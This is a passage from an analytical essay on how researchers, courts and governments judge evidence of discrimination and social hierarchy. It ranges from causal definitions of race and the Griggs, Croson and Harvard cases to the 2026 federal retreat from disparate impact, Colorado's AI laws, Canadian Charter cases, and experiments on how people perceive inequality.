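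Zhang and Hosoi (2024), in *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality*, list four possible explanations of lasting gaps: differences in preferences and behavior, unconscious bias, unrepaired past harm, and present institutions that work against some groups. They also model how a neutral rule can sustain a gap. Suppose a bank lends to everyone with at least an 80 percent chance of repaying. Paying on time raises a borrower's future chance by 5 points, and paying late lowers it by 10, so a borrower with an 80 percent chance gains 2 points on average. If 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of another qualify, all with an 80 percent chance, the first group's average rises by 1.2 points and the second's by 0.8, and the gap grows although the bank ignores group membership. The model shows only that this could happen, but it means a lack of bias today is weak evidence that a gap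 will close.

### Whether race and sex are separate causes

Most of these methods estimate what would have happened if a person had been of a different race or sex, with everything else unchanged. Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann argue in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020) that this approach rests on a mistake about what race and sex are. A causal diagram represents sex as a trait that a person has first and that then causes other things, such as their occupation or share of the housework. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think many of these supposed effects are part of what being a woman means in a given society. They help constitute sex as a social status, much as the power to sentence people is part of being a judge rather than an effect of it.

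If Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right, a researcher can't change someone's sex in a diagram and leave the rest of their social position alone. Some women at Berkeley, for example, applied to English instead of engineering. A researcher who holds that choice fixed removes something that gave their sex its social meaning, and then asks whether the rest affected admission. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would have people ask how the category's meaning would change if such features were different, and whether it is wrong to treat someone with that status in that way, a moral question that statistics alone can't answer.

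Causal researchers define the effect of race in two main ways. Gaebler and colleagues study perceived race, which an experimenter can change by altering a name or the wording of an arrest report, so nobody has to imagine a person with a different race and an otherwise identical life. Knox and colleagues imagine replacing one person with another of a different race at the same place and time, engaged in the same criminal activity. The whole "bundle of sticks" that makes up race changes, including skin tone, dialect and clothing, so they don't have to separate race from the traits that go with it.

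Given these answers, the experiments still provide evidence. Employers contacted fewer applicants with Black names, whatever race turns out to be. But researchers still have to choose which features belong in the bundle and which to hold fixed. If an employer rejects applicants who speak a dialect common among Black Americans, an experiment that gives everyone the same speech will miss it, while one that treats dialect as part of race will count it as discrimination. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue persuasively that this choice depends on a view about the social meaning of race, but a researcher who explains the choice can still measure something useful.

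### Measuring conditions instead of group membership

A different approach is to measure the conditions in which people live. *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* proposes that researchers look for structural injustice in "social determinants". These have to meet three conditions:

1. They describe a context, such as a neighborhood or an institution, and not an individual.
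2. Social forces such as funding or policy substantially shape how they vary between contexts.
3. If they are averages over people, the boundaries of the group do not depend on the characteristic being measured.

School funding per pupil in a ZIP code counts as evidence of social hierarchy, but the ZIP code itself does not, because it is only a label and cannot be improved.

The proposal reveals differences that don't appear in comparisons by race and sex. Among Black women in California, median annual income was $38,000 in the least deprived areas, $23,800 in the middle ones and $18,800 in the most deprived. In one health system that applied the same screening guideline everywhere, white women in poor areas had their first breast-cancer screening on average more than three years later than white women in rich areas. In a simulation, giving the poor areas the rich areas' screening ages raised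 early detections from 1,367 to 1,461 per 10,000 screenings. In a theoretical model of college admissions, a racial quota can burden applicants from poor areas who don't belong to the favored group.

These figures are weaker evidence of injustice than they appear. The deprivation index includes income, so people naturally earn less in places that score badly on it. People with low incomes also move to cheap areas, so their addresses may be a result of their poverty rather than its cause. The paper disclaims causal conclusions from the screening simulation. The admissions model assumes that race is unrelated to academic preparation among applicants from the same region, which leaves out any discrimination within a school.

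The definition also doesn't say which conditions are unjust. Social forces shape both a neighborhood's school funding and its number of golf courses, and someone has to explain why only school funding matters. The proposal is most useful for finding places where help would do good. It is less suited to detecting hierarchy, because a deprived area may contain people of every group, and a group can have low standing even in prosperous areas. To study hierarchy, a researcher would need to measure both conditions and group membership, and see how far each accounts for the other.

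### History and testimony

Historical documents can show what numbers leave out, such as the intentions behind a policy. The redlining maps of the 1930s show that officials gave neighborhoods lower ratings partly because of their residents' race. A critic who argues that the maps helped cause today's segregation needs further evidence, because the documents establish the wrong but not its later effects. Daniel Aaronson, Daniel Hartley and Bhashkar Mazumder compared neighborhoods on either side of the old boundaries and found that the maps reduced home ownership and increased segregation in later decades. Price Fishback and his colleagues found that the boundaries largely followed existing economic differences, which makes the maps' effect harder to isolate.

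Testimony can reveal events that officials never recorded. Fryer also used a national survey in which civilians described their contacts with the police. After adjustment, Black respondents' odds of reporting force were about 2.8 times those of white respondents, compared with about 1.2 times in the New York police records. The survey covered the whole country and more kinds of contact, and it lacked detailed information on location, so comparing the two figures does not directly test who was telling the truth. Fryer thought the truth probably lay between the two.

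People can misremember, and someone who gets no reply to a job application can't know whether an equally qualified stranger did. They can speak more reliably about what an officer said or did to them. But official records also rely on testimony. The University of Cincinnati officer who shot Samuel DuBose reported that DuBose's car had dragged him, but body-camera footage showed no dragging. A researcher who adjusts for "civilian behavior" may be adjusting for what the officer under suspicion said the civilian did. In work on standpoint theory, philosophers discuss the separate question of whether people at the bottom of a hierarchy are generally better at recognizing it.

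### From discrimination to hierarchy

Discrimination, even when established beyond reasonable doubt, shows a social hierarchy only if the disadvantages run in the same direction. Kline and colleagues found that some companies favored men and others favored women, which is unfair to the individuals concerned but does not by itself rank one sex above the other. For race, their data were compatible with each of the 108 companies either favoring white names or treating the names equally.

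Disadvantage must also affect power, standing or resources over a substantial part of life. In the same experiment, applicants over 40 were 0.6 percentage points less likely to hear from an employer. But older Americans hold much of the country's wealth and many of its political offices, so this penalty is poor evidence that they are a subordinate group. To show that Black Americans are a subordinate group, a critic would combine the hiring results with evidence from areas such as policing, health care and wealth, and with signs of low standing, such as difficulty getting officials to answer for mistreatment.

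The critic then has to show that the disadvantages last and reinforce one another. Studies that follow families over generations can show whether children inherit their parents' position. Studies of linked decisions, like the experiment on work experience, can show whether a disadvantage in one decision leads to a disadvantage in the next. Gaps would count against a hierarchy if they closed within a generation, changed direction from one area of life to another or had no effect on people's standing, even if some discrimination remained.

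A critic doesn't always have to find present discrimination, though. If a group's position is lasting and broad, neutral rules may be enough to maintain it, as in the lending model. A critic who argues this has to identify the rules and show that changing them would weaken the ranking.

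## What courts and governments accept as proof

Judges have to decide discrimination cases even when the economists who testify disagree, so they rely on rules about which gaps between groups count as evidence, who has to explain a gap and who loses if nobody can. Choosing these rules means taking a position on both contested questions. An unintended gap is legal, however long it has lasted, if the plaintiff has to prove intent, but some unintended gaps are illegal if the employer has to justify any large gap. American officials have recently moved far from the second rule toward the first.

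### Griggs and the three steps

Before 1965, Duke Power's Dan River plant in North Carolina employed Black workers only in the labor department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any other operating department. On the day Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which bans employment discrimination, took effect, the company began requiring newcomers to the better departments to pass two aptitude tests as well as hold a high school diploma. About 34 percent of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12 percent of Black men. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, had found in another case that 58 percent of white candidates and 6 percent of Black candidates passed a set of tests that included these two.

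The lower courts found no intent to discriminate in Duke Power's diploma and test requirements, but in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the workers. Employees who had never met the requirements were doing well in the same jobs, and the company had not studied whether a diploma or a test score predicted good work. The Court also linked the workers' difficulties to the inferior education they had received in segregated schools. Although Duke Power did not run those schools, after *Griggs* it could not let their effects exclude workers through its hiring requirements unless the job called for those requirements.

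Congress wrote the disparate-impact claim into Title VII in 1991. It has three steps:

1. The plaintiff shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer then has to show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by identifying an alternative that has less impact and serves the employer's needs, and that the employer refuses to adopt.

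The claim is a compromise between formal and substantive fairness. Employers must justify unequal results, but they can keep a test that measures what the job requires, even if unjust schooling produced the gap in scores. A hiring version of Green's perfect risk score, one that predicted job performance without error, would easily pass the second step.

The plaintiff also has to connect the gap to something the employer did. In *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery pointed out that the cannery jobs went mostly to nonwhite workers and the better jobs mostly to white ones. The Supreme Court held that this comparison was not enough and that the workers had to identify the specific practice responsible. Identifying one could be difficult when an opaque algorithm combines hundreds of inputs, but the 1991 Act lets a plaintiff treat a whole decision process as one practice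 if its elements cannot be separated for analysis.

### The four-fifths rule

Hiring rates for two groups are almost never identical, so enforcers have to decide how large a gap matters. In 1978 the EEOC and three other federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the guidelines' rule of thumb, the agencies generally regard it as evidence of adverse impact if a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate.

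Suppose an employer hires 100 of 200 white applicants and 35 of 100 Black applicants. The hiring rates are 50 and 35 percent, and their ratio is 0.7, which falls short of the four-fifths rule. The employer would have had to hire 40 Black applicants to meet it. The table compares this employer with a very small one and a very large one. The last column gives the gap between the two rates in standard errors, and courts often become suspicious when it exceeds two or three.

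| White applicants hired | Black applicants hired | Ratio of rates | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 200 | 35 of 100 | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,500 of 10,000 | 0.9 | 7.1 |

The small employer fails the four-fifths rule even though chance could easily explain its gap. The large one passes, but its gap is almost certainly not due to chance, and 500 more Black applicants would have jobs if it had hired them at the same rate as white applicants. Under the Guidelines, enforcers should also consider statistical and practical significance, which allows for both situations. In the experiment by Kline and colleagues, employers contacted applicants with Black names about 92 percent as often as applicants with white names. The four-fifths rule would not flag a gap of that size, even though the experiment is strong evidence of discrimination.

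The result also depends on which decision one examines. The rule covers employment, but Berkeley's admissions figures illustrate the problem. Across the university, women's admission rate was 78 percent of men's, just under the threshold. Among the six largest departments, only department A fell below it, and men were the disadvantaged group there.

In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a state agency had used a written test that 54 percent of Black candidates and 80 percent of white candidates passed. It then promoted a larger share of its Black candidates than of its white ones. The Supreme Court held that this overall result was no defense, because Title VII protects each person whom an unjustified test excludes, even though the evidence against the test concerns groups.

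### Intent and "societal discrimination"

Claims based on statistics are much harder to win under the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), Black applicants to the Washington, D.C., police had failed a verbal test about four times as often as white applicants. The Supreme Court held that a disproportionate effect alone does not violate the Constitution and the plaintiffs needed to show a discriminatory purpose.

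*McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987) shows how hard it can be to prove unconstitutional discrimination with statistics. A study of Georgia murder cases found that, after adjustment for 39 other factors, the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high if the victim was white. The Supreme Court assumed that the study was valid but upheld Warren McCleskey's death sentence, five votes to four, because he had not proved that anyone in his own case acted with a discriminatory purpose. The majority called disparities in sentencing "an inevitable part of our criminal justice system". A defendant who brought a constitutional challenge to COMPAS using only ProPublica's error rates would face the same difficulty.

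Governments must also meet a demanding standard of proof when they want to use race to remedy an inequality. Richmond, Virginia, required the main contractor on each city construction project to subcontract at least 30 percent of the contract's value to minority-owned firms. Half the city's population was Black, but minority-owned firms had received only 0.67 percent of the city's main construction contracts over five years. In *City of Richmond v. J. A. Croson Co.* (1989), the Supreme Court struck down the program.

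Justice Sandra Day O'Connor thought the city should have compared minority firms' share of contracts with their share of qualified firms, which the city did not know. If they made up 1 percent of qualified firms, receiving 0.67 percent of contracts would be a modest shortfall. She suggested that the low number of Black contractors might reflect career choices as well as past discrimination in education and the economy. A general history of "societal discrimination" could not justify a racial quota, because it gave no guide to how large the remedy should be or when it should end. The city could, however, act on evidence that it or the local industry had excluded qualified minority firms.

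Justice Thurgood Marshall replied in dissent that exclusion from the trade was why there were so few minority contractors. Using the number of qualified firms as the baseline would therefore hide the effect of the exclusion. This is the "bad control" problem again, except that the Court made one choice of baseline a legal requirement.

### Two analyses of Harvard's admissions

Students for Fair Admissions, a group opposed to racial preferences, sued Harvard in 2014. It argued, among other things, that Harvard held Asian American applicants to a higher standard than white ones. Peter Arcidiacono, an economist at Duke University, analyzed six years of admissions files for the plaintiffs and found a penalty against Asian Americans. David Card, an economist at Berkeley, analyzed the same files for Harvard and found no significant penalty.

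Arcidiacono and Card disagreed most sharply about the "personal rating", a score that Harvard's admissions officers gave applicants for qualities such as kindness and courage. Among applicants in the top tenth academically, about 30 percent of white applicants received a high personal rating, compared with about 22 percent of Asian Americans. Arcidiacono left the rating out of his main model because he thought it was itself biased. Card included it because Harvard used it and because it might reflect real differences in essays and references.

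An invented example shows why it matters whether a model adjusts for personal ratings. Suppose two groups of 1,000 applicants have equal academic records, and 300 people in the first group and 200 in the second have high personal ratings. The college admits 20 percent of those with high ratings and 5 percent of the rest, whatever their group, so it admits 95 people from the first group and 80 from the second. A model that adjusts for the rating shows no gap, and one that leaves it out shows a gap of 1.5 percentage points. Both calculations are correct, but the gap is discrimination if the officers rated equally kind people differently by group, and not if the ratings are accurate.

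The economists also disagreed about whom to include. Arcidiacono excluded recruited athletes, children of alumni or staff, and applicants of special interest to the dean. They were about 5 percent of applicants but around 30 percent of those admitted, and Harvard gave them preferences that ordinary applicants did not get. Card included them because they competed for the same places. If Harvard penalized only ordinary Asian American applicants, Card's average would understate the penalty they faced. Card also adjusted for parents' occupations and analyzed each year separately, while Arcidiacono pooled the years.

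Arcidiacono and two colleagues later published their preferred estimate that Harvard would have admitted Asian Americans at a 19 percent higher rate without the penalty. Adjusting for the personal rating removed less than half of the penalty, so their disagreement with Card did not depend on the rating alone.

Judge Allison Burroughs ruled for Harvard in 2019. She accepted that implicit bias might have slightly affected the personal ratings, but thought teachers' and counselors' references might also explain the difference. She found no intentional discrimination. An appeals court agreed. The Supreme Court reversed the judgment in June 2023 without settling the economists' dispute.

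Chief Justice John Roberts relied on evidence that Harvard's consideration of race, which favored Black and Hispanic applicants, reduced the number of Asian Americans it admitted by 11.1 percent. He reasoned that when places are limited, an advantage for some applicants is a disadvantage for others. He also held that Harvard's goals, such as training future leaders, were too vague for a court to measure, and that its program relied on stereotypes and had no end point. Following *Croson*, he rejected remedying societal discrimination as a justification.

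The justices disagreed about what racial gaps show. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, dissenting in a companion case about the University of North Carolina, described large gaps in wealth, health and education and traced them to slavery, segregation and government policies that had excluded Black families from home ownership. She argued that this history made it unfair for a university to ignore race. Justice Clarence Thomas replied that such statistics do not establish that race caused any individual's situation, and that many Black people are better off than many white people. His argument, which resembles Sowell's, is a good reason not to infer an applicant's history from group averages, but it doesn't refute Jackson's account of how the gaps arose.

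One of Jackson's examples wrongly claimed that having a Black doctor more than doubles a high-risk Black newborn's chance of survival, which is impossible when nearly all newborns live. The underlying study of Florida births reported a smaller racial gap in deaths when Black doctors treated the newborns. In 2024 George Borjas and Robert VerBruggen reanalyzed the data and found the effect largely disappeared after they adjusted for very low birth weight. The evidence for the wealth gap and its history is much stronger.

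### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025, President Donald Trump's Executive Order 14281 directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. The Justice Department quotes the order's claim that disparate-impact liability creates "a near insurmountable presumption" of unlawful discrimination from differences in outcomes. This overstates Title VII, because an employer can defend a practice that causes a gap by showing that it is job-related. But preparing that defense can be expensive, so an employer may prefer to avoid the gap.

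Several agencies changed their rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers recipients of federal money, such as schools and police departments. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations, arguing that the statute bans only intentional discrimination and that Congress had never added a disparate-impact claim to it. The Transportation Department did the same on June 10, 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds ‘Disparate Impact’ Civil Rights Regulation* (2026).

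The Education Department similarly rescinded its disparate-impact rule on July 23, effective immediately and without public comment, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The department had applied the standard most notably to school discipline, since schools suspend and expel Black students more often. It argued that fear of federal enforcement had forced schools into racial balancing. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also gave up disparate-impact cases that summer, on the grounds that they exceed its authority and effectively require companies to make decisions based on race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

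The Title VI changes leave a large gap in enforcement. *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) barred private citizens from suing over disparate impact under Title VI, so only federal agencies could bring these claims. If a police department's software sends far more patrols to Black neighborhoods, residents who complain to the Justice Department under Title VI now need evidence that someone intended the disparity.

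Title VII is harder to change, because the statute itself allows disparate-impact claims and workers can bring them on their own. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, disputed the EEOC's interpretation of the statute. Its *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) argues that holding employers liable for effects alone pushes them to make decisions based on race, which the government may not do directly or indirectly.

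The main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). In New Haven, Connecticut, 58 percent of white candidates and 32 percent of Black candidates passed an exam for promotion to fire lieutenant, a ratio of 0.54. The city discarded the results of this and a similar exam for captain because it feared a disparate-impact suit. White and Hispanic firefighters who had done well sued and won. The Supreme Court held that the city needed strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case before it could discard the results, and that it had no such evidence.

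The Office of Legal Counsel proposes to keep disparate impact only as a way to detect hidden intent. Employers would need to show only that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid purpose. Plaintiffs would have to prove that the practice itself, rather than outside factors, caused the gap between groups, and that an alternative with a smaller gap would work equally well at no greater cost or burden. The reasoning is that an employer who refuses such an alternative probably wants the gap, but one who refuses a worse or more expensive alternative has an innocent explanation.

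These limits would make *Griggs* a difficult case. The office presumes that aptitude tests and high school graduation requirements are related to the job, and Duke Power used both. The office answers that the plant's segregated jobs and the date the company introduced the tests suggested intentional discrimination, even though the trial court found none. That is a plausible reading of the facts, but the justices accepted the trial court's finding and ruled for the workers on other grounds.

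The proposals also fit the 1991 Act poorly. Congress required employers to prove business necessity, but a presumption that ordinary requirements are job-related would remove much of that burden. The Act also requires courts to define an alternative practice by the law as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before *Wards Cove*. The office nonetheless cites *Wards Cove* for the rule that an alternative must be equally effective, including in cost. It also cites an earlier opinion, but only four justices joined the relevant part. The office answers that judges should read a statute narrowly if a broader reading would raise serious constitutional problems.

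Its argument about incentives is stronger, since New Haven did what the office fears. But employers can respond to a gap without treating anyone differently by race, for example by dropping a test that does not predict performance. The 1991 Act also forbids them to adjust test scores or set different cutoffs by race, so an American employer could not lawfully add 40 points to one group's scores, as the college in the earlier example did.

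Civil rights groups reply that discrimination is not always explicit. Sixty organizations wrote that the Education Department was denying "the existence of systemic discrimination", and Michael Pillera of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law told the Associated Press that an unnecessary barrier has essentially the same effect as open exclusion. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, applies the argument to hiring software in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She warns that such systems can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer cannot explain, and she would ask whether any screening tool measures what the job requires.

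An intent standard is poorly suited to algorithms if the goal is to remove unnecessary barriers. A model trained on past hiring decisions can reproduce their bias without anyone wanting it to, so there may be no discriminatory motive to find. People who think only intentional discrimination is wrong will accept that result, while those who agree with *Griggs* will object that the employer never had to justify the barrier.

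Disparate impact under Title VII survives the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion, which binds only the EEOC, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Private suits continue, including *Mobley v. Workday*, over hiring software. But the EEOC has begun to withdraw its own guidance. It rescinded two nearly 40-year-old documents on June 30, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), and voted in October to rescind its 2012 guidance on criminal records, according to Colvin's *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (2026).

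The 1978 Guidelines, which include the four-fifths rule, were still in effect when the office issued its opinion. The EEOC has since sent the White House a proposal to rescind them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Courts could still use the four-fifths ratio without the Guidelines, because it is simple arithmetic. Losing workforce data might matter more. Law360's *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports* describes an EEOC vote to propose that employers no longer report the demographics of their workforces. Investigators can use these reports to decide where to look, though the reports alone prove little about hiring.

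### Colorado's two laws

Colorado tried to make companies that build or use high-risk AI systems take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined such discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavors people because of certain protected traits. The law exempted systems intended to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination.

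Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued on April 9, 2026, and the federal government joined the case on its side two weeks later. The Justice Department (2026) objected to the duty to prevent unintentional disparate impact and to the exception for diversity. The department's complaint, quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, applies the argument from *Ricci* to software, claiming that companies would feel pressure to adjust their systems until the disparities disappeared.

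The exception raises the separate question of whether the law may treat a preference for a subordinate group differently from a preference for a dominant one. Someone who thinks fairness law should reduce social hierarchy has a reason to treat them differently. The federal government holds that equal protection forbids this. The court did not have to choose between these views, because the parties agreed to pause the case and Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law on May 14.

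Colorado's new AI law, the General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, drops the duty of care. It also drops the requirements that companies run risk-management programs, assess their systems' impact and report to the attorney general, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*. The law's definitions no longer mention algorithmic discrimination. From January 1, 2027, a company has to tell people when an automated system materially influences a decision about matters such as work, housing, credit or public benefits. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain the system's role. That person can then ask to correct inaccurate data and to have a human reconsider the decision, as far as is commercially reasonable. The right to correction does not cover predictions or scores, and only the attorney general can enforce the law.

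These rights could help a woman rejected by a lender because her file contained somebody else's debt. They would do much less for someone who suspects that the lender rejects qualified Black applicants more often than white ones. A notice about one applicant's case does not show how the system treats others, and companies no longer have to produce the assessments that might have shown it. Existing discrimination law still applies, but anyone bringing a claim would have to get the statistics needed for its first step from another source.

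Even the new duties may go unenforced for a while. The court's order of April 27 also covers any replacement passed in the same session. It bars enforcement for violations up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, and xAI doesn't have to file that request until 28 days after the state adopts its final rules. The hearing on those rules was scheduled for October 26 (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). By mid-November the docket showed neither an injunction request nor a ruling on the merits.

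The federal government has continued to put pressure on Colorado. According to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*, the FTC has proposed to warn companies that they risk deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" AI outputs to comply with laws in Colorado and elsewhere. The FTC is assuming that the unaltered output is the accurate one. That is sometimes true, but the hospital score that used spending to measure medical need became more accurate when researchers altered it.

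### Ewert and Sharma in Canada

Canadian constitutional law starts closer to substantive fairness. Section 15 of the Charter of Rights and Freedoms covers laws with discriminatory effects, whatever their purpose, and expressly permits programs to improve the conditions of disadvantaged groups. Claimants still need evidence, and two cases about Indigenous people show how much the outcome can depend on the kind of evidence. Indigenous people are about 5 percent of Canada's population but nearly a third of its federal prisoners.

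Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences, challenged five tools that the Correctional Service of Canada used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. Researchers had developed and tested them mostly on non-Indigenous people. He argued that nobody had shown the tools worked for Indigenous prisoners, for whom a high score could mean stricter custody or delayed release.

In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled for Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner who challenged the prison service's use of assessment tools that had not been shown to be valid for Indigenous prisoners. The court relied on a statute that requires the service to take all reasonable steps to keep its information about prisoners accurate. The service had known of concerns about the tools since 2000 but had not done the research to resolve them. Ewert did not have to prove that the tools gave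 wrong results. The majority wrote that officials must abandon the assumption that "all offenders can be treated fairly by being treated the same". The court declared that the service had breached its duty but did not order it to stop using the tools.

His constitutional claims failed. To show that the tools violated his right to liberty, he needed evidence that they overestimated the risk of Indigenous prisoners or had no rational connection to public safety, and he had shown only that they might be inaccurate. The Court also found too little evidence for his equality claim. The missing evidence was a study that compared the tools' predictions with later behavior for Indigenous and non-Indigenous prisoners, much as ProPublica did in Broward County. The Correctional Service was far better placed than a prisoner to carry out such a study. The Service's failure to do so counted against it under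 the statute, but he still had to supply the evidence for his Charter claims.

Cheyenne Sharma, a young Ojibwa woman, was behind on rent and facing eviction with her daughter when she agreed to bring nearly two kilograms of cocaine into Canada. She had no criminal record, and her grandmother had survived a residential school, one of the institutions that separated Indigenous children from their families. A judge might once have let her serve her sentence at home, but in 2012 Parliament had ruled this out for her offense and many others. She argued that the change discriminated against Indigenous offenders.

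In *R. v. Sharma* (2022), the Supreme Court of Canada voted five to four to reject Sharma's challenge to a 2012 law that ended home sentences for certain offenses. The majority accepted that prisons hold far too many Indigenous people, but held that she had to show that the law created or contributed to a disproportionate effect on them. She could have used statistics showing that the law sent a larger share of Indigenous than of non-Indigenous offenders to prison.

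Suppose judges had previously let 40 percent of Indigenous people convicted of these crimes, and 20 percent of others, serve their sentences at home. Ending the option would affect Indigenous offenders twice as often. If the figure had been 30 percent for both groups, the majority's comparison would show no disproportionate effect, even if Indigenous people were heavily overrepresented among those convicted. A comparison with the whole population would still show a disproportionate effect, so the result depends on the baseline, as it did in Richmond.

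Justice Andromache Karakatsanis, writing for the four dissenters, did not think that a claimant always needs statistics. In 1996 Parliament had introduced home sentences and told judges to consider alternatives to prison, with particular attention to the circumstances of Indigenous offenders. It did so partly because so many of them were in prison. The dissenters thought courts could infer from this history, and from the role home sentences played for Indigenous offenders, that removing the option would affect them differently.

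The majority's test keeps courts from striking down an Act of Parliament merely because it operates in an unequal society. The inference the majority declined to draw could also have been wrong. If judges rarely gave home sentences to Indigenous people convicted of these crimes, removing that option would have changed little. But the comparison the majority suggested requires sentencing records broken down by offense and Indigenous identity, which a defendant can't collect. If the state hasn't compiled them either, a claimant can lose because nobody has measured the effect, just as they would if someone had measured it and found none.

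## Who answers the two questions, and why evidence does not settle them

People can disagree about how large a gap between groups is, what caused it and whether it is unjust, even when researchers have measured it. Experiments suggest that people's attitudes to equality affect what they notice, and that new evidence often does not change their views on policy. Judgments about social hierarchy therefore depend partly on who makes them.

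### What people notice

Kteily, Sheehy-Skeffington and Ho (2016), in *Hierarchy in the Eye of the Beholder*, measured people's "social dominance orientation", or how strongly they favor some groups ranking above others. In the first study, 707 Black and white Americans rated the power of various groups from 1 to 7. On average, they gave white Americans 5.8 and Black Americans 3.7. People who favored hierarchy more strongly tended to see smaller gaps in power between races, sexes and classes. The correlation was −0.43, so social dominance orientation accounts for about 18 percent of the variation in the gaps people saw. The pattern held among Black and white participants, men and women, and rich and poor.

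Nobody knows the correct power ratings, and people may give different ones because they live in different surroundings. Later studies therefore showed everyone the same drawings of organizations, with stick figures arranged in a pyramid. People who favored hierarchy again reported less inequality. Offering some of the 335 participants in one study a chance at a $12 bonus for accuracy made no difference, which Kteily and colleagues took as a sign that people were reporting what they really saw. But participants may have seen the same pyramid and disagreed about what counts as "very unequal", just as two people can agree that a room is at 18 degrees and disagree about whether it is cold. A bonus wouldn't remove that disagreement.

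A memory test avoids this problem. After looking at four pyramids, 577 people tried to pick each one out from five versions. Those who favored hierarchy tended to choose versions that were too flat, and those who opposed it tended to choose versions that were too steep, though the evidence for the second tendency was weaker. The correlation was only −0.11, which means attitudes accounted for about 1 percent of the variation in people's choices. Attitudes do seem to affect memory, but the much larger disagreement about real groups probably has other sources too, such as experience, news and different ideas of what power is. The test is also useful because it could detect errors on both sides. *Exploring Egalitarianism*, a review of the field, notes that research with the social dominance scale has concentrated on the harm that opponents of equality do.

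Hannah Waldfogel and colleagues (2021) ran five studies with 8,779 participants to test who notices inequality without prompting. In one study, about 1,400 people judged whether a group of men and a group of women had the same number of moneybags. Egalitarians were slightly more accurate (accuracy had a correlation of −0.08 with favoring hierarchy), and they were no more likely to call equal amounts unequal.

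In another of these studies, participants saw the résumés of 56 job applicants and learned whom a company had hired. For some participants the company favored white applicants, and for others it favored minority applicants to the same degree. The researchers then asked what had stood out about the hiring. About half of strong egalitarians mentioned the bias when it was against minorities, but fewer than a quarter did when it was against white applicants. Roughly a quarter of people who favored hierarchy mentioned the bias in either case.

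If these results hold outside the laboratory, egalitarians are better at spotting the kind of inequality that concerns MacKinnon and Green, but they are also likely to miss some cases in which a procedure disadvantages a group that usually does well. An auditing team would therefore do better with both egalitarians and non-egalitarians on it.

### How people react to a gap

Campaigners often assume that people who see the extent of racial inequality will want to reduce it. Hetey and Eberhardt (2014), in *Racial Disparities in Incarceration*, tested this on 62 white voters at a train station near San Francisco. At the time, California's "three strikes" law could impose 25 years to life for a minor third offense. An experimenter showed each voter a video of 80 prisoners' mug shots. Some voters saw a video in which 25 percent of the prisoners were Black, roughly the share in the state's prisons.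 The others saw one in which 45 percent were Black, the share among people imprisoned under the three-strikes law. The experimenter then offered the voters a real petition to soften the law.

Both groups thought the law was too harsh, but 15 of 29 voters signed in the group that saw fewer Black prisoners, compared with 9 of 33 in the other group. The difference is large, but one more signature in the second group would have made it statistically insignificant at the usual 5 percent level.

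The second experiment had a clearer result. Hetey and Eberhardt gave 164 white New Yorkers written figures about the state's prisons and asked whether they would have signed a petition against stop-and-frisk. When the figures put the Black share of prisoners at 40 percent, 33 percent said yes. When the figures put it at 60 percent, only 12 percent did. The second group was also more worried about crime, which explained part of the difference. (No one had to sign anything this time, so the answers are weaker evidence about behavior.)

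Later results are mixed. In the first experiment in *Structurally unjust*, which had 241 white American participants, support for three-strikes laws did not differ between those who read that 60 percent of prisoners were Black and those who read that 40 percent were. In the second, with 245 participants, those who saw the 40 percent figure supported the laws more than those who saw no racial figures. But the reaction depended on what people believed about racism. Among egalitarians who saw the figure, those who thought of racism as a matter of laws and institutions supported the three-strikes laws less than those who didn't. The paper also lists earlier experiments in which information about racial disparities had no effect, and others in which it increased support for punishment.

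Stephens-Dougan found a similar reaction during the pandemic. In an experiment with 591 white Americans, reported in *White Americans' Reactions to Racial Disparities in COVID-19*, information about the disparities reduced support for safety precautions among racially prejudiced participants. Such a backlash is possible but does not always occur. A statistic given without an explanation leaves people to supply their own, and someone who reads that most prisoners are Black may think of unjust sentencing or of dangerous criminals.

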